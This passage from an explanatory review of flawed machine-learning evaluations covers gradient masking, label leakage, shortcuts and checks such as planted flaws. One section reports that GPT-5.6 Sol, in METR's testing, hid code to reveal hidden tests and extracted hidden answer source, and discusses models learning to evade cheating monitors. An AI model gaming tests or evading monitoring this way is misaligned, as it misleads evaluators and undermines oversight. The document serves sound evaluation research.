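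To reduce the network's influence over the attacks used to train it, Tramèr and colleagues added attack images made on other, fixed networks. With three such networks, there was less masking (the ratio of one-step to iterative loss recovered to 18%), and the error rate under the worst transferred attack fell from 40.8% to 33.4%. But attackers with access to the new network could still break it with iterative or random-step attacks about as easily as the old one.

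Training on the random-step attack didn't solve the problem either. A digit classifier trained this way scored over 90% against that attack but 18% against a 20-step one.

Later work found that the degenerate solution can appear abruptly. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) used one-step training with a random starting point on CIFAR-10 and reached 45% accuracy against projected gradient descent at ε = 8/255 after six minutes of training. With some settings, though, accuracy against this iterative attack suddenly fell to near zero in the middle of training, while accuracy against the one-step attack kept rising. They named this catastrophic overfitting. To guard against it, they ran a short iterative attack on a few training images at regular intervals and stopped training when accuracy dropped.

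Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, showed that a random start isn't a real cure, because the collapse returns at larger budgets. They added a penalty to the training loss that grows when the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby, *x* + η, point in different directions:

$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(x, y),\; \nabla_x L(x+\eta, y)\big)$$

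This discourages the bending directly, and it allowed one-step training to work at budgets where it had previously collapsed.

### An attack that corrects mistakes

Removing the leak can create a different problem. For one-step evaluations, Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing the true label with the network's predicted label, ŷ. In the two-class example, the added pattern then depends on ŷ, so it gives the network no information about the true label beyond its own prediction. CleverHans, a widely used software library of attacks, adopted the predicted label as its default for this reason.

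But the network is sometimes wrong. With two classes, a wrong prediction means ŷ = −*y*, and the attack becomes

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\hat{y} \cdot \text{sign}(w) = x + \varepsilon\, y \cdot \text{sign}(w)$$

It moves the image away from the predicted label, which in this case is toward the correct one.

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) found this error in the published evaluation of a defense by Sen and colleagues. The attack worked, but the evaluation gave it the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so on some images it turned a wrong answer into a right one. When Zimmermann and colleagues used the true label, robust accuracy fell drastically. Their own test for weak attacks did not reveal the error because it uses a model that classifies every unaltered image correctly, which makes the predicted and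 true labels the same.

Suppose, for example, that a model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and the attack flips 500 of those to wrong answers but also corrects 120 of the 200 original mistakes. The evaluator then counts 420 correct answers and reports 42% robust accuracy. The correct figure is 30%, because the attacker is allowed to leave an image unchanged, so all 200 original mistakes should count as failures. An evaluator who counts them that way and attacks only the other 800 images can safely use the predicted label, since it is the true label for those images. However, if the attack takes only one step, it could then leak the label again.

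### Fragile features and shortcuts

Shortcuts enter this picture through the question of why adversarial examples exist in the first place. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of them come from patterns that really do predict the label but that a small alteration can reverse. With labels *y* = ±1, a feature *f* is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed alteration:

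$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A fragile feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards a network for using such features because they raise its accuracy. People may not be able to see these features.

The main evidence comes from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They took the CIFAR-10 training photographs, picked a random target class for each, and altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then relabeled the photograph with the target class. To a person, the labels would seem unrelated to the pictures, with a cat labeled "ship", for example. A new network trained only on this dataset classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. It must have learned something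 from the alterations that also holds for real photographs.

In a harder version, every class had a fixed target, so all the cats got the same wrong label. The visible content of the pictures was now actively misleading, but the new network still scored 43.7%.

Gabriel Goh, one of several researchers who replied in the online journal *Distill*, found that the first experiment had its own leak. Making a cat look like a ship to a network also slightly strengthens the robust features of ships, so those features were still slightly related to the new labels. A simple model that used only robust features learned enough from the relabeled photographs to reach about 24% on the normal test. With fixed targets, it reached only about 7%, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% from the fixed-target version is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% from the first experiment.

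Preetum Nakkiran objected that some adversarial examples are just bugs. He constructed alterations that fool one network but not others, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues answered that their argument requires only that some adversarial examples come from useful features. They added that Nakkiran's alterations fit their view because they don't fool other networks, whereas the same alteration would fool different networks if they all relied on the same features.

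Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later disputed how useful the fragile features are in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They found that these features help little when networks learn from images without labels, for example by filling in masked parts of a picture. They describe the features as something close to shortcuts that work only within one style of training.

Whether a fragile feature is a shortcut depends on the task. The feature works on new photographs from ordinary sources, so it can support a claim about ordinary accuracy. For a claim about security it is a shortcut, because it fails once someone can alter the input. On the most plausible reading of the exchange, reliance on such features explains much, but not all, of image classifiers' vulnerability to altered inputs.

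In one experiment, a shortcut feature of this kind caused gradient masking. Ortiz-Jiménez, de Jorge and colleagues (2023), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, added a faint pattern to each training image that depended only on its class. The pattern made classification easier but was too weak to withstand an attack. One-step adversarial training then collapsed at perturbation budgets where it normally works. They argue that learning to combine the pattern with the rest of the image makes the network's loss surface more curved, which defeats the one-step attack. Because they added the pattern themselves, the experiment doesn't show how often natural clues have the same effect.

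### When the tested system finds the leak

The classifiers in these cases benefited from leaks that their evaluators had accidentally created. A system that can write and run programs can also look for leaks during the test.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, encountered this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. It counts a model as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

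The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Each choice assumes something about what the model would have done without the leak. Imagine ten long tasks, of which the model solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Counting the four as failures gives 30%, leaving them out gives 50%, and counting them as successes gives 70%. If the model had worked honestly throughout, it would have solved between three and seven tasks, but the results don't show how many. Leaving the four out assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the others. Excluding cheating attempts also left METR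 with no data for several of the longest tasks.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. Even when a model doesn't cheat, METR's tasks can't measure horizons much beyond 16 hours, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. METR judged that the model was not far ahead of others, based on the general trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI shared. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the published summary, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in a later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

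This case combines a leak with a search that can fail. The hidden tests reached the model, and METR can correct only for the cheating it detects. Any cheating it misses counts as an honest success, so even the 11.3 hours could be too high. METR also says that the rate of cheating may depend on how the instructions are worded, so the same model might have scored differently with a different prompt.

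Training against a monitor could make detection worse, much as one-step training weakened the one-step attack. Penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating rewards both less cheating and cheating that is harder to detect. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training would pressure the model to conceal its intentions. It says it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less often, since they may have learned to evade the monitoring.

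## Which checks for impossible results work for both?

Kurakin and colleagues noticed label leaking because their network was more accurate on attacked photographs than on unaltered ones. A valid attack can't have that effect, so they could tell that the evaluation was faulty before they knew why. In a limiting-case check, the evaluator looks for impossible results deliberately, by running the evaluation in a setting where the right answer is obvious in advance and distrusting it if it gives a different answer. This works for masking, leakage and shortcuts because the evaluator doesn't need to know the model's true score in the setting that matters.

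### Five signs of a failed search

If every alteration in a set *S*₁ also belongs to a larger set *S*₂, then

$$\max_{x' \in S_1} L(x') \;\le\; \max_{x' \in S_2} L(x')$$

so an attacker who gains options can't end up with a lower maximum loss. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking, and most of them are violations of this rule.

The simplest check is whether measured robust accuracy rises as the attack's budget grows. True robust accuracy can't rise, because every alteration allowed at ε = 4/255 is also allowed at 16/255. The result for the ballot-scanning network described earlier fails this check, since measured accuracy rose from 16.8% to 64.7%. The check also works on individual images. If an attack changes an image's classification at the small budget but fails to at the large one, it has certainly missed an adversarial example, and no statistics are needed to establish that.

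Another sign is that *an unlimited attack falls short of 100% success*. Without a limit, an attacker can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a ship, so an adversarial example exists for practically every image. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, make the slightly weaker demand that accuracy at high distortion fall to the level of random guessing. An attacker can achieve this by turning every image into the same gray square. A model with ten classes must then give the same answer every time, which is right for about a tenth of a balanced test set. If an attack with no limit leaves accuracy above that level, it is not searching properly.

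It is also suspicious if *a black-box attack beats a white-box attack*, because an attacker with access to the model's internals could ignore them and run the black-box attack. The one-step-trained Inception network from the previous section showed this sign. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image, since two attacks can have the same success rate but succeed on different images. There should be very few images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds. However, many gradient-free attacks need the model's confidence scores, and in 2019 the best gradient-free attacks did poorly against randomized models, so the absence of this sign means little for such defenses.

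When a one-step attack beats an iterative one, the iterative attack has probably got stuck at a point where no small step raises the loss. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* proposes that the opposite pattern can also be a warning sign, when switching from a reasonable one-step attack to a stronger attack greatly reduces accuracy. The same Inception network showed this sign too.

The last sign is that *random sampling finds adversarial examples* where gradient attacks find none. Suppose a share *q* of the allowed alterations fools the model. The chance that *N* random tries include at least one of them is

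$$1-(1-q)^N$$

Athalye and colleagues suggest at least 100,000 tries. With that many, the chance of at least one success is 95% if *q* is about 3 in 100,000, and a working gradient attack should have found a region that large. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence than finding something. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion.

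### Accuracy above the clean score

The comparison of robust with clean accuracy, which exposed label leaking, also follows from the rule about larger sets. An attacker may leave an image unchanged, so true robust accuracy is never higher than clean accuracy.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* includes one network that breaks this rule and several other networks used to test the five signs. The table gives each network's accuracy, in percent, at classifying CIFAR-10 photographs. AutoAttack, an ensemble of strong attacks, gives the best available estimate of true robustness. The budget is 8/255 unless the table lists another.

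| Training method | Clean | One step | Projected gradient descent | The same at 16/255 | The same, unlimited | Gradient-free | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step adversarial training | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 4.0 | 73.0 | 39.0 |
| Feature Scatter | 87.0 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 61.5 | 0.0 | 67.0 | 39.0 |
| Gradient clipping | 93.0 | 54.0 | 11.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 41.0 | 0.0 |

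The first network scored six points above its clean accuracy under the one-step attack, and doubling the attack's budget raised the score further, to 88.5%. Neither result is possible with a valid attack, so each was a reason to distrust this one.

Projected gradient descent overestimated the robustness of the other three networks, and the checks helped less with each one. Adversarial Interpolation failed the unlimited check by only four points. Feature Scatter passed it, but doubling the budget lowered its accuracy by only 6 points, while nine other published defenses in the study each lost at least 26. Gradient clipping showed none of the four signs that can be checked from the study's figures, and an evaluator would have reported 11.5% for a network with no robustness. The only sign of a problem was the additional one, the large gap between the one-step attack and the stronger ones.

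### Looking inside the attack

The five signs require running several attacks and deciding how large a discrepancy is worrying. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, replaced some of this judgment with six measurements, most of which a computer can take while the attack runs:

- *Unavailable gradients*: the gradient at the image is exactly zero, or computing it causes an error.
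- *Unstable predictions*: the loss changes sharply between neighboring points. They draw 100 points within a distance of 0.001 of the image, compute the average relative change in the loss, and raise an alarm at 10%.
- *Silent success*: the attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a later point that wasn't one.
- *Incomplete optimization*: the attack was still making progress when it stopped.
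- *Transfer failure*: the altered image fools the substitute model used to create it, but not the defended model.
- *Unconstrained attack failure*: the attack fails even with an unlimited budget.

For incomplete optimization, let $\hat{L}^{(i)}$ be the best loss that the attack has found after *i* of its *n* steps. The indicator measures how much of the total improvement came in the last *k* steps:

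$$D = \frac{\big|\hat{L}^{(n)} - \hat{L}^{(n-k)}\big|}{\max_i \hat{L}^{(i)} - \min_i \hat{L}^{(i)}}$$

With *k* = 10, an alarm goes off if *D* is at least 1%. Silent success is a common software fault. Pintor and colleagues found it in the projected gradient descent implementations of the four most-used attack libraries, including CleverHans.

They then re-evaluated seven defenses on 100 test images each, repairing the attack wherever an indicator raised an alarm:

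| Defense | Original attack | Repaired attack | Indicators that pointed to the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure |
| k-winners-take-all, which makes the loss very noisy | 67% | 9% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 0% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimization |
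| An ensemble of diverse networks | 48% | 0% | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure |
| A detector of adversarial examples | 77% | 1% | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 1% | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure |
| Deep neural rejection, which can refuse to classify | 75% | 3% | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure |

No indicator flagged an undefended network with 0% robust accuracy or an adversarially trained one with 48%, so the indicators don't flag every model. But Pintor and colleagues mostly chose defenses that other researchers had already broken. The table therefore shows that the indicators can explain known failures, but it is weaker evidence of how many unknown ones they would find.

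The indicators also helped to judge automatic attacks. Two versions of the same strong attack, differing only in their loss function, measured the robust accuracy of defensive distillation at 99% and 0%. The version that measured 99% triggered the indicators for unavailable gradients and unconstrained failure, so an evaluator who ran only that version would still have known not to trust its result.

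Pintor and colleagues also ran two automatic attacks on six more recent models, most of them from RobustBench, a public ranking of defenses. The unlimited attack failed on at least two of ten images for every model, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. This may be too harsh on the models. On a network that Carmon and colleagues trained with extra unlabeled data, the unlimited attack failed on three or four of the ten images, depending on the loss function. But in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, an ordinary unlimited attack on Carmon and colleagues' defense succeeded every time. A failed check shows a problem with one attack on one model, and a different attack may work on the same model.

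### Shuffled labels

In ordinary accuracy testing, the counterpart of an unlimited attack is a dataset with nothing to learn. A researcher can create one by randomly shuffling the labels among the records, then repeat the whole analysis on it. The inputs no longer predict the labels, so the model should do no better than chance. If it beats chance over many shuffles, the procedure is leaking information about the test labels to the model.

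For instance, a researcher who uses all 100 people to choose among the 10,000 random measurements, as in the earlier example, will score above chance with shuffled labels too. In the brain-scan study by Rosenblatt and colleagues, attention problems happened to serve as a similar check, because the clean analysis couldn't predict them at all.

The researcher has to shuffle the labels before selecting the measurements. Shuffling afterward hides the leak, because the selected measurements have no connection to the new labels. The researcher also has to give all copies of a record the same random label, so that a model that memorized one copy can answer correctly for another. If each copy gets its own random label, the test will miss the duplicates.

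Shuffling the labels can reveal a faulty procedure, but it misses some kinds of leakage. If a patient's blood-pressure drugs give away the diagnosis, shuffling the diagnoses breaks that link, and the score falls to chance, as it would in a sound study. The test misses shortcuts, such as the length of a news article, for the same reason. Finding such clues in the data requires a different check.

### Hiding part of the question

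A partial-input baseline leaves the labels alone and removes something that the task is supposed to need. The best possible accuracy of a model that sees only a part *p* of the input is

$$\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\max_y P(y \mid p)\Big]$$

If *p* contains no information about the answer *y*, this is the share of the most common answer. With three equally common answers and 1,000 questions, a model with no information about the answers would usually score between 30% and 36%.

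Research on natural language inference made this check well known. In that task, a model is given two sentences and must predict whether the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The hypothesis alone should not reveal the answer, since "nobody is playing music" contradicts some premises and follows from others. But in 2018, Gururangan and colleagues found that models given only the hypothesis were right much more often than if they had always guessed the most common label. The researchers used such a model to divide test sets into easy and hard questions, as Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*.

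Brown and colleagues studied benchmarks made of questions about images and videos. The usual check is to give a model the questions without the images or videos. This shows which questions the model can already answer without seeing them, but not which it could learn to answer from patterns in the questions. For example, the answer to more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a benchmark about the layout of rooms in videos, is "2". Another benchmark, CV-Bench, includes questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while bookcases are the closer object in none of the 42 that mention them.

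To measure such patterns, Brown and colleagues trained a text-only model on the benchmark's own test questions. They divided the test set into five parts, trained the language model Qwen2-7B on the questions and answers in four of them, and scored it on the fifth. After five rounds, the model had answered every question without having trained on that question. Its score before this training shows how much it could answer from general knowledge, so the gain measures what it learned from the other test questions:

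| Benchmark | Text-only score before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

MMStar served as a control because it already excluded questions that language models could answer blind. Before training, the model did about as badly on MMStar as on the multiple-choice questions in VSI-Bench. Training then added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on those VSI-Bench questions, a large difference that the simple blind test had missed. By contrast, training hardly helped on MMMU, a set of college-level questions, although the larger model GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the pictures, probably because it had already learned many of the answers.

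A check like this can itself have leaks. Several questions in VSI-Bench are about the same room, so a random split puts related questions into both the training and the scoring parts. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a room together, the gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points. They also used a second, simpler model with hand-made features, such as the typical size of an object, and they recommend a variant of the shuffling check for it. Shuffling the answers in the scoring part should not change any of the feature values for that part. Any values that do change were computed from the answers. They excluded some features for this reason.

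With multiple-choice questions, an even simpler version is to show a model only the answer options. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, argue that a model can succeed on this test without using a shortcut. Suppose the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model would be using a shortcut if it chose the can as the only option connected with drinks. But it might instead work out that the question is probably about recycling and answer that question correctly.

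In a test to tell these cases apart, three leading language models answered from the options alone and then guessed the question. Another model judged whether the guess matched the real question, and a correct answer counted as a shortcut only if the guess was wrong. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, the models chose the right option 83% of the time, but only 6% of the questions counted as having shortcuts. On HellaSwag, which asks how a described scene continues, 31% of the questions did.

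The 6% does not show that TruthfulQA is free of problems. Balepur and colleagues found 47% of its questions online, and a model that has memorized a question can also reconstruct it from its answer options. Their count of shortcuts would then classify contamination as innocent reasoning. The automatic judge also agreed with human annotators only 82% of the time.

### Agents that do nothing

For AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software, the equivalent of an empty question is an empty answer, and an agent that does nothing should score zero. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tried this on τ-bench, where agents handle customer requests for an airline or a shop. The agent that did nothing passed 6% of the shop tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% of the airline tasks for an agent based on GPT-4o.

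Some of the airline tasks are impossible on purpose. For example, a customer may ask to change a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the agent should look up the rules and refuse. The benchmark counts this as a success if the database is the same afterward, so an agent that does nothing also passes. An agent that copied the whole database into its reply would pass another 2% of the airline tasks, because the scoring program only checks whether the right text appears somewhere in the reply.

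An evaluator has to report scores on the impossible tasks separately from scores on the tasks that require some action. Subtracting 38 points from every agent's score would not correct the problem, because good agents should also pass the impossible tasks. If an agent scores 35%, all of its successes might be among the impossible tasks, or all might be among the other 62%, so its success rate on the tasks that require action could be anything from 0% to 56%.

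Zhu and colleagues found the same weakness in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, where a language model judge accepted empty replies to questions with no answer. According to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), an agent that does nothing still passes 5 of the 115 shop tasks in τ-bench's test set.

Most checks for masking have a counterpart for leakage or shortcuts:

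| Idea behind the check | Weak search for adversarial examples | Test that is too easy |
|---|---|---|
| Leave nothing to recognize or learn | With an unlimited budget, accuracy should fall to zero | With shuffled labels, accuracy should fall to chance |
| Take away useful information | Black-box attacks should do no better than white-box ones | A model that sees part of the input should do no better than chance |
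| Use no skill | Random changes should not succeed where gradient attacks fail | An agent that does nothing should score zero |
| Make the task strictly harder | Accuracy should never rise with a larger budget, or above clean accuracy | No exact counterpart, because one test set rarely contains every difficulty of another |

### What a pass or a failure proves

Passing any of these checks proves little. Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may still succeed when none of the six indicators is triggered, and they compare this to software testing, which can't show that a program has no bugs. Brown and colleagues likewise describe a small gain from training on test questions as only a lower bound, since a stronger model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed. A text-only model also can't detect clues in pictures, so it would have missed the photographer's tag on the horse pictures.

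A model can even pass an extreme test, such as one with the evidence removed, by using a shortcut. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained models to decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. When all the insufficient examples in training contained a fixed "no evidence" marker, a model learned to recognize that marker perfectly. It then misclassified all 54 examples in which the evidence was related to the claim but didn't settle it. Testing the model with the evidence removed would have suggested that it could recognize insufficient evidence.

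The meaning of a failed check differs more between the two kinds of artifact. If random changes or a black-box attack succeed where a gradient attack failed, the defended model has made actual errors, so its reported robust accuracy is too high. If a model that sees only part of the input scores above chance, a shortcut is available, but the full model may still be answering the questions properly.

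Balepur and colleagues' results illustrate the difference. If models relied on shortcuts in the answer options, we would expect them to do better on questions with those shortcuts. Averaged over 12 benchmarks, ten language models correctly answered 73% of the questions with shortcuts and 77% of those without. This is weak evidence that the models didn't use the shortcuts, because the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty for other reasons.

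Evidence from VSI-Bench suggests the opposite. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made from the benchmark's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 without them, so the model could make nearly all of the improvement without seeing the videos. They then removed the 54% of questions that were easiest to guess from answer patterns. On the remaining questions, the same training raised the score by 17.4 points with the videos and 11.7 without. These scores still don't show how the model answered any particular question when it could see the video. To find that out, an evaluator has to keep the question the same and change the image so that the right answer changes. The second version of the VQA benchmark does this with pairs of similar images. A model that relies only on the wording will give the same answer for both images and get at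 least one wrong.

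## Can an evaluation be tested by planting a flaw in it?

A planted control tests a search for flaws in an evaluation by adding a known flaw and checking whether the search finds it. An airport can test its baggage screeners the same way, by sending a fake gun through the scanner. If the screeners miss it, their finding no guns in other bags is no evidence that those bags were safe. Likewise, a search that misses the planted flaw can't support a claim that the evaluation has no other flaws.

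Zimmermann and colleagues compare the evaluation of a defense to a mathematical proof. Critics have usually had to break a defense before anyone doubted it, which is like having to disprove a theorem instead of pointing to a mistake in its proof. A planted control can reveal a mistake in the evaluation without breaking the defense. The defense might still be robust, but the evaluation would no longer be evidence that it is.

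### The binarization test

Their test turns the defended model into a two-class model that is certain to have an adversarial example near each test image. For every image *x*, the evaluator takes five steps:

1. Make altered copies of *x*. In most of the experiments, 999 of these were inner points, with random changes smaller than the budget ε, and one was a boundary point, with every pixel value changed by exactly ε.
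2. Run the copies through every layer of the defended model except the last. These layers are the feature extractor *f*\*, which turns an image into a list of numbers that the last layer uses to choose a class.
3. Train a new last layer, *g*, to put *x* and the inner points in class 0 and the boundary point in class 1. Skip the image if *g* can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the attack from the defense's original evaluation on the new model.
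5. Run a random search with roughly as many tries.

The new model is *h*(*x*) = *g*(*f*\*(*x*)). If $x_b$ is the boundary point, then

$$h(x) = 0, \qquad h(x_b) = 1, \qquad \max_i |x_{b,i} - x_i| = \varepsilon$$

so $x_b$ is an adversarial example within the budget. The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds an adversarial example, whether the planted one or another. A good attack should score close to 1.

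Keeping the feature extractor makes the result relevant to the original defense, because anything in those layers that blocks the attack will still block it. Zimmermann and colleagues also scaled the new layer's outputs to the same range as the old layer's. Very large outputs can by themselves reduce a gradient to zero, as they did in the ballot-scanning networks.

They applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defenses, using 512 CIFAR-10 images and a pass mark of 0.95. Eleven of the 13 evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defenses, so the result mainly shows that the test detects weak evaluations. The 13 were not a random sample, so the failure rate can't be used to estimate how common weak evaluations are.

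### Two defenses that nobody had broken

The other two failures led to new discoveries. The attack that Sarkar and colleagues had used to evaluate their defense scored 0.04, meaning it found an adversarial example for only 4% of the images, although every image had one. Zimmermann and colleagues then found a mistake in how the code handled batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal numbers using their average and spread. These statistics should stay fixed once training ends, but the evaluation did not freeze them, so the model's behavior changed during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues froze the statistics and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0 on the test. The defense's robust accuracy fell from the published 60.15% to at most 1%.

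Yang and colleagues' defense uses a detector that rejects suspicious images, so an attack has to fool both the classifier and the detector. This requires two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted example is one that the detector accepts. But the detector was built for a different task and may reject almost nothing here, so an attack could pass while ignoring it. The inverted version therefore requires the attack to find an example that the detector rejects. An attack that takes the detector into account should pass both.

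The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 because it targeted only the classifier. Zimmermann and colleagues designed a new attack that also made the altered image's internal features resemble those of a normal image. This attack scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The Yang case also shows that evaluators can't use the test score to correct a published figure. The original attack succeeded on 26% of the images in the regular test but on only about 1% in the real evaluation, even though at least 88% of the images there had adversarial examples. This attack found the planted examples much more easily than the natural ones.

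### How hard should the planted example be to find?

A poor attack will pass a test that is too easy, while even an attack that works well on the real defense may fail one that is too hard. Evaluators can make the test harder by adding inner points, which train the new layer to assign more of the surrounding region to class 0. Adding boundary points makes it easier, since each is another adversarial example. They can also move the dividing line between the classes closer to the boundary point, which leaves a smaller region for the attack to hit.

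Zimmermann and colleagues show the effect of moving the line, using a defense by Mustafa and colleagues. That defense had robust accuracy of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71% under three attacks. As the line moved closer to the boundary point, the two weaker attacks and random search succeeded less often, but the strongest attack still found an adversarial example every time.

They recommend starting with the hardest setting and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. If no setting achieves this, the attack fails the test. Otherwise, the evaluator compares the attack with random search at that setting. A 98% success rate is weak evidence that the attack is effective if random search succeeds 90% of the time, but strong evidence if random search succeeds only 5% of the time.

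This comparison explains why one of the two flawed evaluations passed. For Feature Scatter, the defense that also passed the unlimited-budget check in the previous section, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time even with 9,999 inner points, so the test was too easy to reveal a weak attack. The other flawed evaluation, by Sen and colleagues, gave a working attack the wrong labels.

Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Replacing the last layer can also remove the obstacle that defeats the attack. Defenses that classify in an unusual way, such as by nearest neighbors, need their own version of the test.

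An attack can fail the test and still break a defense, as four of the 13 stronger attacks that broke these defenses did. The adversarial examples they found were real, but an even stronger attack might find more. Pintor and colleagues' indicators can help find the cause of a failure, although they apply only to gradient attacks, while the binarization test works with any attack.

### Planting a shortcut

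Researchers often search for shortcuts with explanation methods, which score each word or pixel by how much it contributed to a model's answer. Different methods can give very different scores for the same sentence. On ordinary data, researchers can't easily tell which method is right, because they don't know what the model relied on.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022) describes a Google study that planted a shortcut in training data. The researchers trained BERT, a language model, to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. They inserted two invented words, "zeroa" and "onea", into some of the training reviews. When both words appeared, their order determined the label, whatever the rest of the review said. The trained model classified every review correctly on a test set where all reviews contained both words. A similar model trained on the original reviews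 did no better than chance on the same test set, so the first model must have learned the shortcut.

An accurate explanation method should then rank the two invented words above all others. The researchers measured precision, the share of the top places that these words occupied:

| Explanation method | Precision |
|---|---|
| Gradient L2 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.31 |

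Single-word shortcuts were easy to find. The methods may rank differently elsewhere, since a method that worked for one model sometimes failed for another. Filippova and Ebert also say that researchers should repeat the experiment for shortcuts that aren't particular words. In the Urdu news collection, for example, the shortcut was article length, which a list of important words would not clearly reveal.

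Checking that the model has learned the planted shortcut is essential, because models ignore some clues. Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023), in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, planted clues in recordings used to train detectors of fake speech. They altered all the recordings of one class, either real or fake, and left the other class alone. In the test, they either altered the same class or switched to the other one. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where a detector misses fake speech as often as it rejects real speech. For the simplest of their three detectors, it was 7.92% without any planted clue:

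| Planted clue | Same class altered in the test | Other class altered in the test |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 0% | 98% to 100% |
| White noise | 0% | 100% |
| Silencing the pauses | 0.6% to 2.4% | 82% to 91% |
| Changed loudness | 7.6% to 7.8% | 8.4% to 9.0% |

When MP3 compression was the clue, the detector seemed perfect until the clue switched to the other class, and then it was wrong almost every time. Loudness hardly affected it, so it would be unfair to penalize an explanation method that did not report loudness as a shortcut in this detector. However, the experiment tested the speech detectors, not a method for finding shortcuts.

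### When the method flags everything

Unlike an adversarial example, a highlighted word or pixel doesn't prove that anything is wrong. A method that highlights anything conspicuous could find every planted shortcut, so researchers also need to plant the same clue where it is useless for prediction. Precision on the invented words doesn't measure whether a method highlights clues the model ignores, because it covers only models that used those words.

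Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran this control on pictures of cats and dogs. In one training set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In a second it appeared on half of each, so it gave no information, and in a third it didn't appear. Models trained on the first set used the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar pictures and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

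Five explanation methods then scored the pixels in test pictures. If they worked as intended, they would give the watermark much more importance in the models that relied on it. But the presence of a watermark in a picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the watermarked area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. The methods even gave the watermark more importance in models that had never seen one in training than in models that had learned to use it. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the model, produced pictures similar to the explanations.

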